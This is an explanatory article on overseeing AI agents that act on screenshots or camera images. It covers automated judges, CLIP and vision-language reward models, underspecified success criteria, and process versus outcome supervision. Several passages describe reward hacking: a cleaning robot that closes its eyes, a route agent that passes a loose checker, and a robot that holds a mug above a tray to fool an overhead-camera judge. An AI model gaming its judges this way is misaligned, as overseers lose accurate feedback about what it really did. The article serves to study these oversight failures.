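# Overseeing AI agents that act in visual environments, and automated process supervision

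## What does it mean to oversee an agent that acts on what it sees?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting on them. Many agents work with text alone, but a growing number take in images, such as desktop screenshots or a robot's camera feed. Overseeing such an agent means setting its goal, judging whether its behaviour meets that goal, and using that judgement to correct the agent. The overseer, who may be a person working alone or with AI tools, usually states the goal in an ordinary sentence.

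Nobody can watch everything these agents do, so developers leave much of the oversight to programs and other AI models, which score whole attempts or the separate steps within them. Feedback on the steps is called process supervision, while feedback on the result alone is called outcome supervision. Process supervision is automated when a program or model provides the feedback instead of a person. The research comes partly from AI safety, robotics and the teams who build tests for computer-use agents. These communities have not settled on a shared vocabulary, and what one paper calls a verifier another calls an evaluator or a judge.

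### The loop of observation and action

On a computer, the agent receives a screenshot, outputs an action such as a click or some typing, receives the next screenshot, and carries on until it stops. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write one attempt as

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, aₙ, sₙ)

where each s is a screenshot and each a an action. This is the trajectory, the full record of one attempt with every observation and action in order. Its length runs from a handful of steps for filling in a form to hundreds for a job with several stages.

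Agents that play 3D games also act on what they see. The agent in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) plays commercial video games through the interface a person would use. It takes in video frames and outputs short batches of actions drawn from 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal records, so it has to get its information about the game world from the screen.

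Robots also receive information about their own position. In the standard formulation that Kadam and Parsa (2026) give in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, the model receives images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and readings from the robot's joints. It outputs a "chunk" of several future actions. Chunks help because the models compute a few times a second while a robot needs commands tens of times a second, but they also mean that a robot may make several movements based on one observation. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a typical rig, a two-armed robot with one camera above the space between the arms and another on each wrist. Each prediction sets targets for the joints and grippers over 25 steps. The software shrinks each image from 480 by 640 pixels to 224 by 224 before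 the model receives it, so small details that matter to the task may be lost.

Most of these agents contain a vision-language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines this as a function that takes visual and textual input together and returns text, a score or some other structured output. Given a photograph of a table and the question "is the mug on the tray?", such a model can return an answer or a number. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, often one for each small patch. A language model reads and generates text, and a fusion mechanism lets it draw on the vectors. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model as a vision-language model fine-tuned to output robot actions.

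General-purpose models can now control robots without specialised training. The same entry to a simulated household-robot competition used an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, for 14 of its tasks. It did so because Astra could solve some tasks that the trained robot model could not. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) cites several recent evaluations in which general models issue robot actions directly, though with uneven reliability.

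The agent and its automatic overseer are now often the same kind of model, so they may share blind spots. SIMA 2, for example, is a Gemini model, and when it learns by itself in a new game, Gemini models set the tasks and supply the rewards. *FormalJudge* (2026) opens with Juvenal's question about who will watch the watchmen, and proposes checking agents with formal logic.

### A red mug and a tray

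Suppose someone tells the two-armed robot: "put the red mug on the tray". A small child could follow the instruction. An overseer who wanted to be sure that the robot had followed it would need to check

- that the object is a mug and is red, and not the red bowl or the orange mug next to it;
- that it rests on the tray, and not on the table in front of the tray, where a low camera angle makes the two overlap;
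- that the gripper has let go, and that the mug stays put afterwards;
- that the mug is intact, with its contents still inside;
- that the robot knocked nothing else over on the way;
- that the robot then stopped, instead of going on to rearrange the table.

Only the first two items are in the sentence. The speaker took the others for granted, and may have had no view on some points, such as whether the mug must stand upright, until something odd happened.

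Existing tests contain versions of these checks. On many tasks, the SIMA Team counts a success only if the on-screen text that signals it stays visible for several seconds, and on some it also limits how many actions the agent may take after finishing. The check for knocking things over is harder. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and has a vase in its path. The robot will probably break the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but a real room holds too many breakable things to list.

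### Why watching does not scale

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. The term originally had a more modest meaning. Amodei and colleagues were concerned about how long it takes to evaluate a model's work. Their example was an office-cleaning robot whose true measure of success is how happy the user would be after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible.

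In the 2016 account, an overseer could judge correctly but not often, while in the 2022 account the overseer might be unable to judge correctly at all. Agents that act on images raise both problems, so the term here covers methods for reliably supervising AI systems that are too capable, or take too many actions, for unaided people to check. In visual settings, these problems have four distinct sources.

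The most obvious difficulty is the amount of footage. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 realistic computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the previous edition of the test. Robot datasets are larger still. Kadam and Parsa put the data behind π₀, a widely used robot model, at about 10,000 hours. A reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to watch it all once. One viewing may not be enough, because raters do not always agree on whether the agent succeeded. The SIMA Team collects five independent ratings for each video for this reason.

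Even a very patient overseer can miss a decisive change that is small or brief. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a phone agent that recommended a park in a well-written answer, although a map on the screen 18 steps before the end had shown a closer one. Two of three automatic judges passed the run. In a desktop recording from the same collection, a single preview frame showed text at the top of the picture, although the user had wanted it centred. Every judge that looked at the finished export had accepted it.

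Sometimes the evidence never reaches the screen or the camera. Another agent in *VeriCUA* recorded three clips instead of the one video the user had asked for, then claimed to have finished. Two baseline judges accepted the run as successful, and only the device's media store revealed the error. On the robot's table, a cereal box between the camera and the tray would also hide the evidence. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of visual tasks for testing models, classes even a simple simulated pick-and-place task as only partly observable.

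Finally, the agent may be better at the task than the person checking it. *OS-Omni* (2026) cites human accuracy of 72.36% on the original OSWorld computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* cites 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of those tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. In visual navigation, *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of fourteen general models approached or surpassed the study's human tester on samples of 100 episodes.

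The advantage is uneven. On the long workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of tasks, although two human annotators had worked through each task from end to end as part of quality control. Checking is also a different skill from doing, so someone who could not have found the cheapest flight may still recognise it when shown the prices. How far that helps is uncertain. The speaker in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* argued that AI progress keeps extending the range of tasks models can do, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same.

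It helps to distinguish these problems, because solving one can leave another unsolved or make it worse. A faster judge can review more footage, but it still can't see a mug hidden behind a cereal box. A second camera may show the mug, but it also doubles the footage to review.

### Judges and what people use them for

In nearly all the methods in this field, a judge takes a goal in words and a trajectory, and returns a score. Rosset and colleagues write the judge as a function V(g, τ), where g is the goal and τ is the trajectory. In the simplest case, the output is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Their own judge returns a yes or no for the result, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, and a report that locates the failures. The judge can be a person or a short program, but for open-ended goals it is increasingly a vision-language model.

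A common way to evaluate robots and other agents on video is a progress score, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the task has advanced at a given moment. If the task is to put a mug on a tray, the score might be 0.3 when the gripper closes on the mug and 1 when the mug is on the tray and the gripper has let go. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, built a judge that rates progress once for the whole attempt. It first describes in words what changed from frame to frame, given the actions the agent took, and then compares that description with the instruction.

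Developers and customers use the scores to see how good an agent is. The scores can also be used to train an agent in two ways. One is to keep only the attempts that the judge approves and teach the agent to imitate them. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and receives the score as its reward. A judge whose scores are used to train an agent is called a reward model.

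The third use of a judge is during the run, to choose between candidate actions or to stop the agent before it does damage. This is the most demanding of the three, since the judge has only the trajectory so far and must answer before the agent acts. A judge that does well on finished recordings may not do as well here. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) presents a judge for phone agents, with a variant that can pinpoint unsafe actions, but it tests the judge only on finished recordings and lists live use as unexplored.

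### How a judge goes wrong

A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge counts as a success, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it counts this way. A false negative is a successful attempt that the judge counts as a failure. *CUA-Universe* (2026) uses one judge both to produce its headline score and to select training data. Its researchers checked 480 accepted and 480 rejected attempts by hand and found that five of the accepted attempts were only partial successes and 25 of the rejected ones were full successes. The effect of such errors depends on how the judge is used. In training, a false positive gives the agent a bad example to imitate, while a false negative only discards a good one. In evaluation, a false negative makes the agent look worse than it is.

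Raw agreement between a judge and human raters can mislead when most attempts fail, as they often do. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater says "success". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), human reviewers found 29 successes and 71 failures among 100 attempts at computer tasks. The automatic judge recognised 23 of the successes and all 71 failures. It therefore agreed with the reviewers on 94% of attempts, compared with about 61% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.84. A judge that answered "failure" every time would have agreed with them on 71% of attempts and scored a kappa of 0. The automatic judge had no false positives, but it rejected six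 of the 29 real successes, about a fifth. A reader could not tell this from the agreement rate and kappa alone.

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without doing what the overseer wanted. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. *OSWorld 2.0* warns of a similar problem in computer tasks, where an agent asked for the shortest walking route could earn the points with a driving route if the scoring program checks only the waypoints.

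A reward that differs only slightly from what the owner wants can still lead a robot to the wrong choice. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot's reward counts each room as 1. If the robot must choose between cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning the other two rooms, it cleans the two rooms, because that earns a reward of 2 instead of 1. The owner then gets 2.5 instead of 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the robot's choice would also be the best one for the owner.

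A false positive may matter little in an evaluation, but training can reinforce the behavior that the judge wrongly approved. A robot trained by a judge that sees only the view from one overhead camera could earn full marks by holding the red mug in the air above the tray, because from overhead the mug would appear to be on the tray. Further training would teach the robot to hold the mug there more steadily.

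## How does a sentence about a scene become a test of success?

A programmer who repairs software can usually run the tests that came with it, but the instruction "put the red mug on the tray" comes with no test. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, starts from this difference and argues that once a program acts in the physical world, somebody has to build a way to judge whether it succeeded. In a simulator, a programmer can write a rule about the recorded positions of the mug and the tray. A real camera supplies only images, and every new instruction would need a new rule. Researchers therefore looked for models that could take the sentence and the image and return a score.

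### Scoring by similarity

The early methods relied on CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021 with two encoders. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and the other turns text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. Training on captioned images brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. After training, a smaller angle between an image's vector and a caption's vector indicates a better match.

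Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this measure as an agent's only reward. If x is the vector for the current image and g is the vector for the goal sentence, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (x · g) / (‖x‖ ‖g‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At each step, the software renders an image of the scene, computes R, and passes R to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. "Zero-shot" means nobody trained CLIP for the task.

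An image of a robot also contains a floor, a background and a camera angle, and all of these affect x. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline was "a humanoid robot". They scaled all the vectors to length 1, drew a line through the baseline vector b and the goal vector g, and moved x part of the way towards that line:

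R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(x) + (1 − α) · x − g‖²

Here proj(x) is the point on the line nearest to x, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far x moves toward that point. When α is 0, the formula reduces to the plain cosine. When α is 1, only the difference between the baseline and the goal counts. For the red mug, the baseline might be "a red mug and a tray", so that simply having both objects in the scene would earn less reward.

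The main experiment trained a simulated humanoid to take eight poses, each described in one short sentence. Trained with the plain cosine, the humanoid succeeded in 100% of attempts at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at "hands on hips", and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. One of the researchers, the only rater, watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure was basic and might be biased.

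Standing on one leg may have been physically impossible, because the simulated feet are round. The other two difficult poses look much like ordinary standing, so CLIP may not have been able to distinguish them from it. The baseline correction did not fix any of the three failures, and applying it strongly made the results worse. However, it brought the scores for kneeling closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models.

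Of four CLIP models that the researchers tried on kneeling, the largest produced a success rate of 100% and the other three produced 0%. Yet the models' scores on still images agreed smoothly better with human labels as model size increased. From that comparison alone, a developer could not have predicted the size at which training would start to work.

The look of the scene also affected the success rate. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The sentence was the same each time, so the score evidently depended on things the sentence did not mention.

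### From a similarity to a yes or no

A cosine has no natural point at which the task is done. An image of the mug on the tray might score 0.30 and an image of the mug beside it 0.28, and neither number means success by itself. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, dealt with this by making descriptions compete. They compared the image with the goal and with a set of other descriptions, and converted the similarities into a probability for the goal:

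p(goal) = exp(x · g / T) / Σ exp(x · g′ / T)

The sum runs over all the descriptions g′, including the goal. T is a "temperature", and lowering it exaggerates small differences between the similarities. The reward is 1 if p(goal) is above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that an image scores 0.30 for the goal, "a red mug on a tray", 0.28 for "a red mug next to a tray" and 0.25 for "a red mug in a robot's gripper". With T at 0.01, the probability for the goal is about 0.88. If a second image had the same scores except for 0.295 on "a red mug next to a tray", the probability would be about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.8, the first image would pass and the second would fail, although both are equally similar to the goal. These invented figures show why the choice of alternatives matters. If nobody includes "a red mug held above a tray", the judge can't compare the goal with that situation.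 Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from other goals that they knew to be achievable in the same environment.

They trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. To check the rewards, they measured precision, the share of accepted images that really showed success, and recall, the share of real successes that the judge accepted. Raising β generally improves precision but lowers recall, so a single pair of values is not very informative, and the researchers plotted the whole curve for each model. On recorded attempts from the simulated house, the curves improved as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Agents trained with the more accurate models also earned more of the simulator's true reward. That reward kept rising during training, although it stayed below the reward from CLIP.

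Baumli and colleagues compared four ways of wording the goal for tasks on an Android phone. For Gmail, these would be "Open Gmail", "Open the Gmail app", "Screenshot of Gmail" and "Screenshot of Gmail on Android". The more descriptive and specific wordings worked better. They attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which describe what is in an image and seldom give commands. An overseer would naturally say "open Gmail", so someone or something has to translate the command into a description of the result.

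### Why similarity was not enough

Later work found a more basic problem with comparing vectors. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten CLIP-type encoders on photographs of two objects. Given a caption saying that one object was to the left of the other, each encoder had to rank the correct photograph above its mirror image. After correction for a general preference for unmirrored photographs, the scores lay between 0.471 and 0.510, where guessing gives 0.5. If an overseer asked for the mug to the left of the tray, these encoders would reward either side equally.

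The image vector often still contained the information. A simple classifier trained on the part of the vector that reverses under mirroring recovered left and right with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.99, but the text vectors did not point in a direction that used it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for each encoder, and for nine of the ten they found no wording that did much better than chance. On cluttered photographs, even the trained classifier failed when it had only the single vector for the whole image. They fixed much of the problem by computing each object's position from the separate vectors for small patches of the image, which raised accuracy on the mirror test to between 0.89 and 0.99.

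Similarity scoring is still used where speed matters more than detail. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses CLIP to guide reinforcement learning because it processes an image in about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 2 seconds for a model that writes a caption first. An agent may need millions of rewards in training, so this 400-fold difference can determine whether a method is practical. The paper also reports noisier scores when the relevant objects are small or partly hidden.

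### Asking a model a question

Most recent judges use generative vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. The simplest approach is to show the model a recording and ask whether the robot completed the instruction, but the model can accept too many failures. *VLAW* (2026) trains a robot partly on imagined attempts generated by a video-predicting model, and uses a judge to decide which ones to keep. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, the judge accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures when asked a plain yes-or-no question. About a third of the attempts it accepted were therefore failures.

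*VLAW* then ignored the written answer and used the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes". It accepted an attempt only when this probability was above 0.8, and false positives fell substantially. A strict threshold probably also rejects more real successes, but in training that error does less harm than accepting a failure.

*RoboJev* (2026) presents a similar judge. It receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last image from each of the others. The model's raw scores for "true" and "false" then go through the same kind of formula that Baumli and colleagues used, with an adjustment for any general bias towards one answer. Because the formula now compares two answers to a question, nobody has to think of alternative scenes. The prompt does define failure, including dropped objects, incorrect placement, unfinished attempts and doing the wrong task.

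*TOPReward* (2026) asks the model to judge the statement that a video shows a robot completing the task, and uses the probability the model gives to "True" as the score. The researchers chose that word because it separated successes from failures most clearly. They avoided asking the model for a number because such numbers are often poorly calibrated. Even with these newer models, putting the same prompt into the model's usual conversation format could make the scores substantially worse.

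Another approach is to make the model write down what success would look like before it answers. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) prompts the judge to think about the necessary criteria and to answer "yes" only if all of them hold. The judge may also answer "uncertain". In the prompt's two examples, "pick up" requires that the object is touching the gripper and not the table, while "put in" requires that it is touching the container and not the gripper. *D&A* (2026), whose method describes a video before scoring it, prompts the model to define the fully completed state and then rate each moment by its progress towards that state.

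The wording of the criterion still matters. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) recommends criteria about states, such as "there is one soda can in the trash can", over criteria about actions, such as "the robot placed the soda can in the trash can", because a single image can settle whether a state holds but may contain no evidence about whether an action happened. Baumli and colleagues found something similar with their screenshots three years earlier, although the models are very different.

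None of these techniques has made automatic judges dependable. Li and colleagues cite the FailBench test, in which the best of thirteen judges based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on robot manipulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 0.5.

### What the sentence leaves open

Some errors come from the instruction and would remain even if the judge could see perfectly. Under the criterion for "put in" described above, a mug lying on its side in a box with its handle broken off passes, because it touches the container and does not touch the gripper. The person who gave the instruction would probably disagree. An instruction about a scene typically leaves five things open.

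It can be unclear which object the speaker means. If there are two red mugs on the table, "the red mug" does not identify either. "The mug on the left" may not help if the speaker is facing the robot, since their left is the robot's right. In real-world trials by Zhou and colleagues, a robot dog correctly went to "the second chair on your left", but on the return leg of another task it stopped at the wrong one of several similar chairs. A judge that checks only whether the robot is next to a chair would accept that attempt.

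A test also has to draw a precise line where a person can usually be vague. For example, it has to settle whether a mug is "on" a tray when a third of its base hangs over the edge. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a general-purpose coding agent controlled simulated robots without access to the rules that would decide its success. In 14 attempts at opening a drawer, it pulled the drawer out by between 62 and 136 millimetres and stopped. The rule required more than 140 millimetres, though a human observer might well have called some of those drawers open.

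The sentence also doesn't specify how long the result must last. In the experiments by Baumli and colleagues, an attempt ended as soon as the judge gave a reward of 1, so a single convincing image was enough. Under that rule, a mug that landed on the tray and rolled off a moment later could count as a success. Rocamonde and colleagues required the humanoid to hold its pose for half of the attempt. *VLAW* requires a stack of blocks to stay upright for a short period after the robot has finished.

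How the robot reaches the result may also matter. It could lift the mug onto the tray, push it up over the rim, or tip the table until it slid there. Criteria about states are easier to check partly because they ignore these differences, which is a weakness when the speaker cares about them. Such criteria can also hold before the robot has done anything. For example, "there is one soda can in the trash can" is already true if a soda can was there at the start.

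Finally, the speaker wants the robot to avoid certain side effects. As with the vase in the box-moving robot's path, a designer can forbid some of them but cannot list them all. *VLAW* addresses one side effect, spilling, in its test for scooping, which requires most of the food that the robot transfers to end up in the bowl and not around it.

Whoever settles these questions often puts the answers in code that the agent never receives. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) compared the instructions with the success criteria for 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated test for two-armed robots, and found that they did not match in 19. Of these, nine had a hidden rule, three had a hard numerical threshold and five had both. In one task the criteria required the opposite of the instruction, and in another they contained an error. This count excludes a requirement that both arms return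 to within 15 centimetres and 20 degrees of their starting position. That requirement applied to 33 tasks but appeared in only five instructions.

Such mismatches can make an agent look less capable than it is. *OpenRUA* assigns a main cause to each of 413 failed attempts. In 79 cases, the agent missed a criterion that the instruction did not state, and in another 19 the test contradicted the instruction. Together, these cases make up almost a quarter of the failures. Tests can also overstate an agent's ability. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* describes criteria loose enough to accept attempts that skip the action in the instruction.

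If a model writes the criterion, no one has to code it by hand, but the model must still guess what the speaker wanted wherever the sentence doesn't specify it. Those guesses may be sensible for mugs and poor for an unfamiliar task. Rocamonde and colleagues suggested that a model could discuss the task with the user before training began. Some goals are easier to show than to describe. In *Encore* (2026), an agent given three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 attempts at underspecified tasks, while an agent given only the instructions never succeeded.

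### Can the judge read the finished criterion?

Suppose the overseer answers all five questions and writes: "The red mug that was next to the bowl is standing upright on the tray with its whole base inside the rim. The gripper is not touching it. It has stayed there for two seconds, and no other object has moved." This is a much better test than the original sentence, but it is harder to apply because it requires understanding spatial relations and negation, and checking every object on the table. Several recent benchmarks measure these abilities separately.

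*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested 19 models on 994 instructions about computer screens. The instructions came in pairs that shared a screenshot but differed in a relation, such as "left of" and "right of", which changed the correct target. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked inside the correct target only about 32% of the time. Human annotators chose the correct target on 96.9% of a checked subset, but their task was easier because they only had to choose between two marked candidates.

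Most of the models' errors came from clicking outside both candidates, which happened on 60 to 92% of the items, depending on the model, rather than from misjudging the relation. When Jahin and Parvez marked the two candidates on the screenshot, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%. A judge does not have to click, so the more relevant figure for oversight is how often a model chose correctly when it did hit one of the candidates. It did so 82 to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and position in a list. For whether an item was inside or outside a panel, and whether it was visible or hidden, the models did not do significantly better than chance. The mug criterion depends on a relation of this kind, "inside the rim", although the items for these last two relations were all artificial screenshots, and a tray on a table may be easier or harder.

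Generative models still have some trouble with left and right, though far less than CLIP does. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of 314 questions about "left of" and 83% of 327 questions about "right of". It did better on several other relations, but those results are based on very few questions, such as three for "behind", where it had a perfect score.

A judge that is meant to intervene during a run has to anticipate what will happen next, which seems harder. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) contains questions that require predicting spatial relations. People answered 87.2% correctly, while the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 58.0% and random guessing would give 25.9%. Models with special training on spatial tasks did little better than guessing.

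The main evidence on negation is older. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 79,000 examples from images, videos and medical scans. The models often performed at chance level when they had to distinguish captions that said what was absent. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used language models to negate existing questions about images, producing 7,379 questions with two possible answers. The 20 models tested did substantially worse on the negated versions than on the originals, so negation is a concern for generative judges too. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose. Today's largest models may therefore handle negation considerably better than these results suggest, but an overseer who relies on a condition such as "the gripper is not touching it" would be wise to test first whether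 the model judges it correctly.

There is less evidence on counting. The closest measure here is the list-position part of *GUI-Primitives*, where the five best models were correct on 80 to 83% of items. Those items only required a model to tell the first entry from the second. Robot tests can be more demanding, as some RoboDojo criteria require an exact number of events and permanently fail the attempt if the robot exceeds it.

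An overseer can avoid some of these weaknesses by rewriting the criterion as several short, positive statements about things the camera can see. "The gripper is not touching the mug" could become "there is a visible gap between the gripper and the mug". "No other object has moved" is harder to rewrite, because it would need a separate statement for every other object on the table. Developers often judge computer-use agents with a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria with points attached.

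## How does supervising the steps differ from supervising the result?

A carefully worded criterion can settle whether the red mug is on the tray, but it covers only the end of the attempt. An overseer may also care about what the robot did on the way there. Outcome supervision ignores this, while process supervision judges each step, such as gripping the mug or letting go. Good steps usually lead to good results, so the two kinds of feedback often agree, but they can come apart:

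| | The red mug ends up on the tray | The red mug does not end up on the tray |
|---|---|---|
| **Good steps** | The robot grips the mug, lifts it over the rim, sets it down and lets go. | The robot does the same, but someone pulls the tray away as the gripper opens. |
| **Bad steps** | The robot swings the mug at full speed past someone's face, then sets it down gently. | The robot puts the orange mug on the tray and stops. |

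Outcome supervision rewards both attempts that leave the mug on the tray, even though one of them involved a dangerous swing. Both end in the same scene, so even a perfect judge of that scene could not detect the swing. Process supervision instead rewards the attempts with good steps, including the one that failed only because someone moved the tray.

Researchers use "process supervision" to mean two different things. The first is step-level feedback, in which labels on the steps show where an attempt went wrong. The agent still learns to maximise its total score, but the score contains more information. The second is approval in foresight, in which an overseer approves an action if it looks sensible, without knowing how it will turn out, and training never optimises for the results.

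A method can give feedback on each step without approval in foresight. Suppose a program checks a finished recording, finds that the mug reached the tray, and credits the movements that led there. The robot receives a separate score for each movement, but every score depends on the result. Many automated methods work roughly like this, so the arguments for approval in foresight do not automatically apply to them.

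### Evidence from mathematics

Early experiments on step-level feedback used mathematics because solutions come in written steps and a program can check the answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step.

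One version of the model, trained only on whether its final answers were correct, got 23.5% of them wrong. Another version, trained to imitate full solutions written by people, got 22.3% wrong, so judging by final answers alone, there was little reason to pay for full solutions. But the trace error, which measures mistakes in the reasoning, was 19.8% for the version trained on answers and 11.4% for the version trained on solutions. In one example, the model correctly answered that someone who uses six face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but its explanation claimed that "there are 2 days in a day".

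These trace error rates are rough estimates. Two raters checked each solution. The rate is 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough, and 19.8% is the average of the two.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. A process reward model learned from people who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it had been trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. When they trained the language model against this outcome reward model instead of directly against the answers, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

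The researchers warn that this may not happen outside mathematics, where a wrong step seldom helps reach the right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, a robot may finish sooner if it swings the mug past someone's face.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. The resulting process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each would score about 0.60.

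To test the reward models, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem, had each reward model choose one, and checked the chosen solution's answer. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

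The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them was not a fair test of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data, even though they stopped at the first mistake and so gave no extra information about correct solutions. The researchers attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment, or working out which step caused a failure. When most solutions to a hard problem are wrong, learning where one went wrong is more useful than learning only that it is wrong.

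They also suggest why Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage in final answers. In their own data, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only as the number of step labels grew.

The result seemed to be good news for safety because the supposedly safer method also performed better. Safer methods often reduce performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the result as a negative alignment tax in mathematics and said it was unknown how far it would extend to other domains. The experiments also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so they do not show how reliable the step scores would be if a model were learning to raise them.

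Multiplying step scores may also work less well for visual agents. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on *OSWorld 2.0*. If a judge gave each of 318 calls a 99% chance of being correct, the product would be about 0.04, even if the agent had made no mistakes.

Developers of reasoning models later relied more on outcomes than these results might suggest. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model from 2025, as a case of learning directly from outcomes. In such training, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats learned step scores as a possible supplement to these checks. Several leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know how much they use step-level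 feedback.

Supervising the result is cheaper, since step labels mostly come from human annotators or from the results of sampled continuations, as *LeanPRM* (2026) notes. Supervising the steps with a learned judge also gives models a judge they can exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this brings back a weakness developers had avoided by checking answers with a program.

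### How much information is lost without step labels?

Jia and colleagues asked whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder, or whether current algorithms just make poor use of the data. In their model, an attempt has H steps, and the action a taken in state s at each step earns a true reward r*(s, a). Process supervision reveals every one of these rewards. Outcome supervision reveals only their total:

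R = r*(s₁, a₁) + r*(s₂, a₂) + … + r*(s_H, a_H)

Their method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses this function, r̂, to fill in the missing step rewards, so that an algorithm designed for process supervision can use the data. Their main theorem limits how wrong r̂ can be about a new policy π, meaning a new way of choosing actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

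|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡| / δ) / n)

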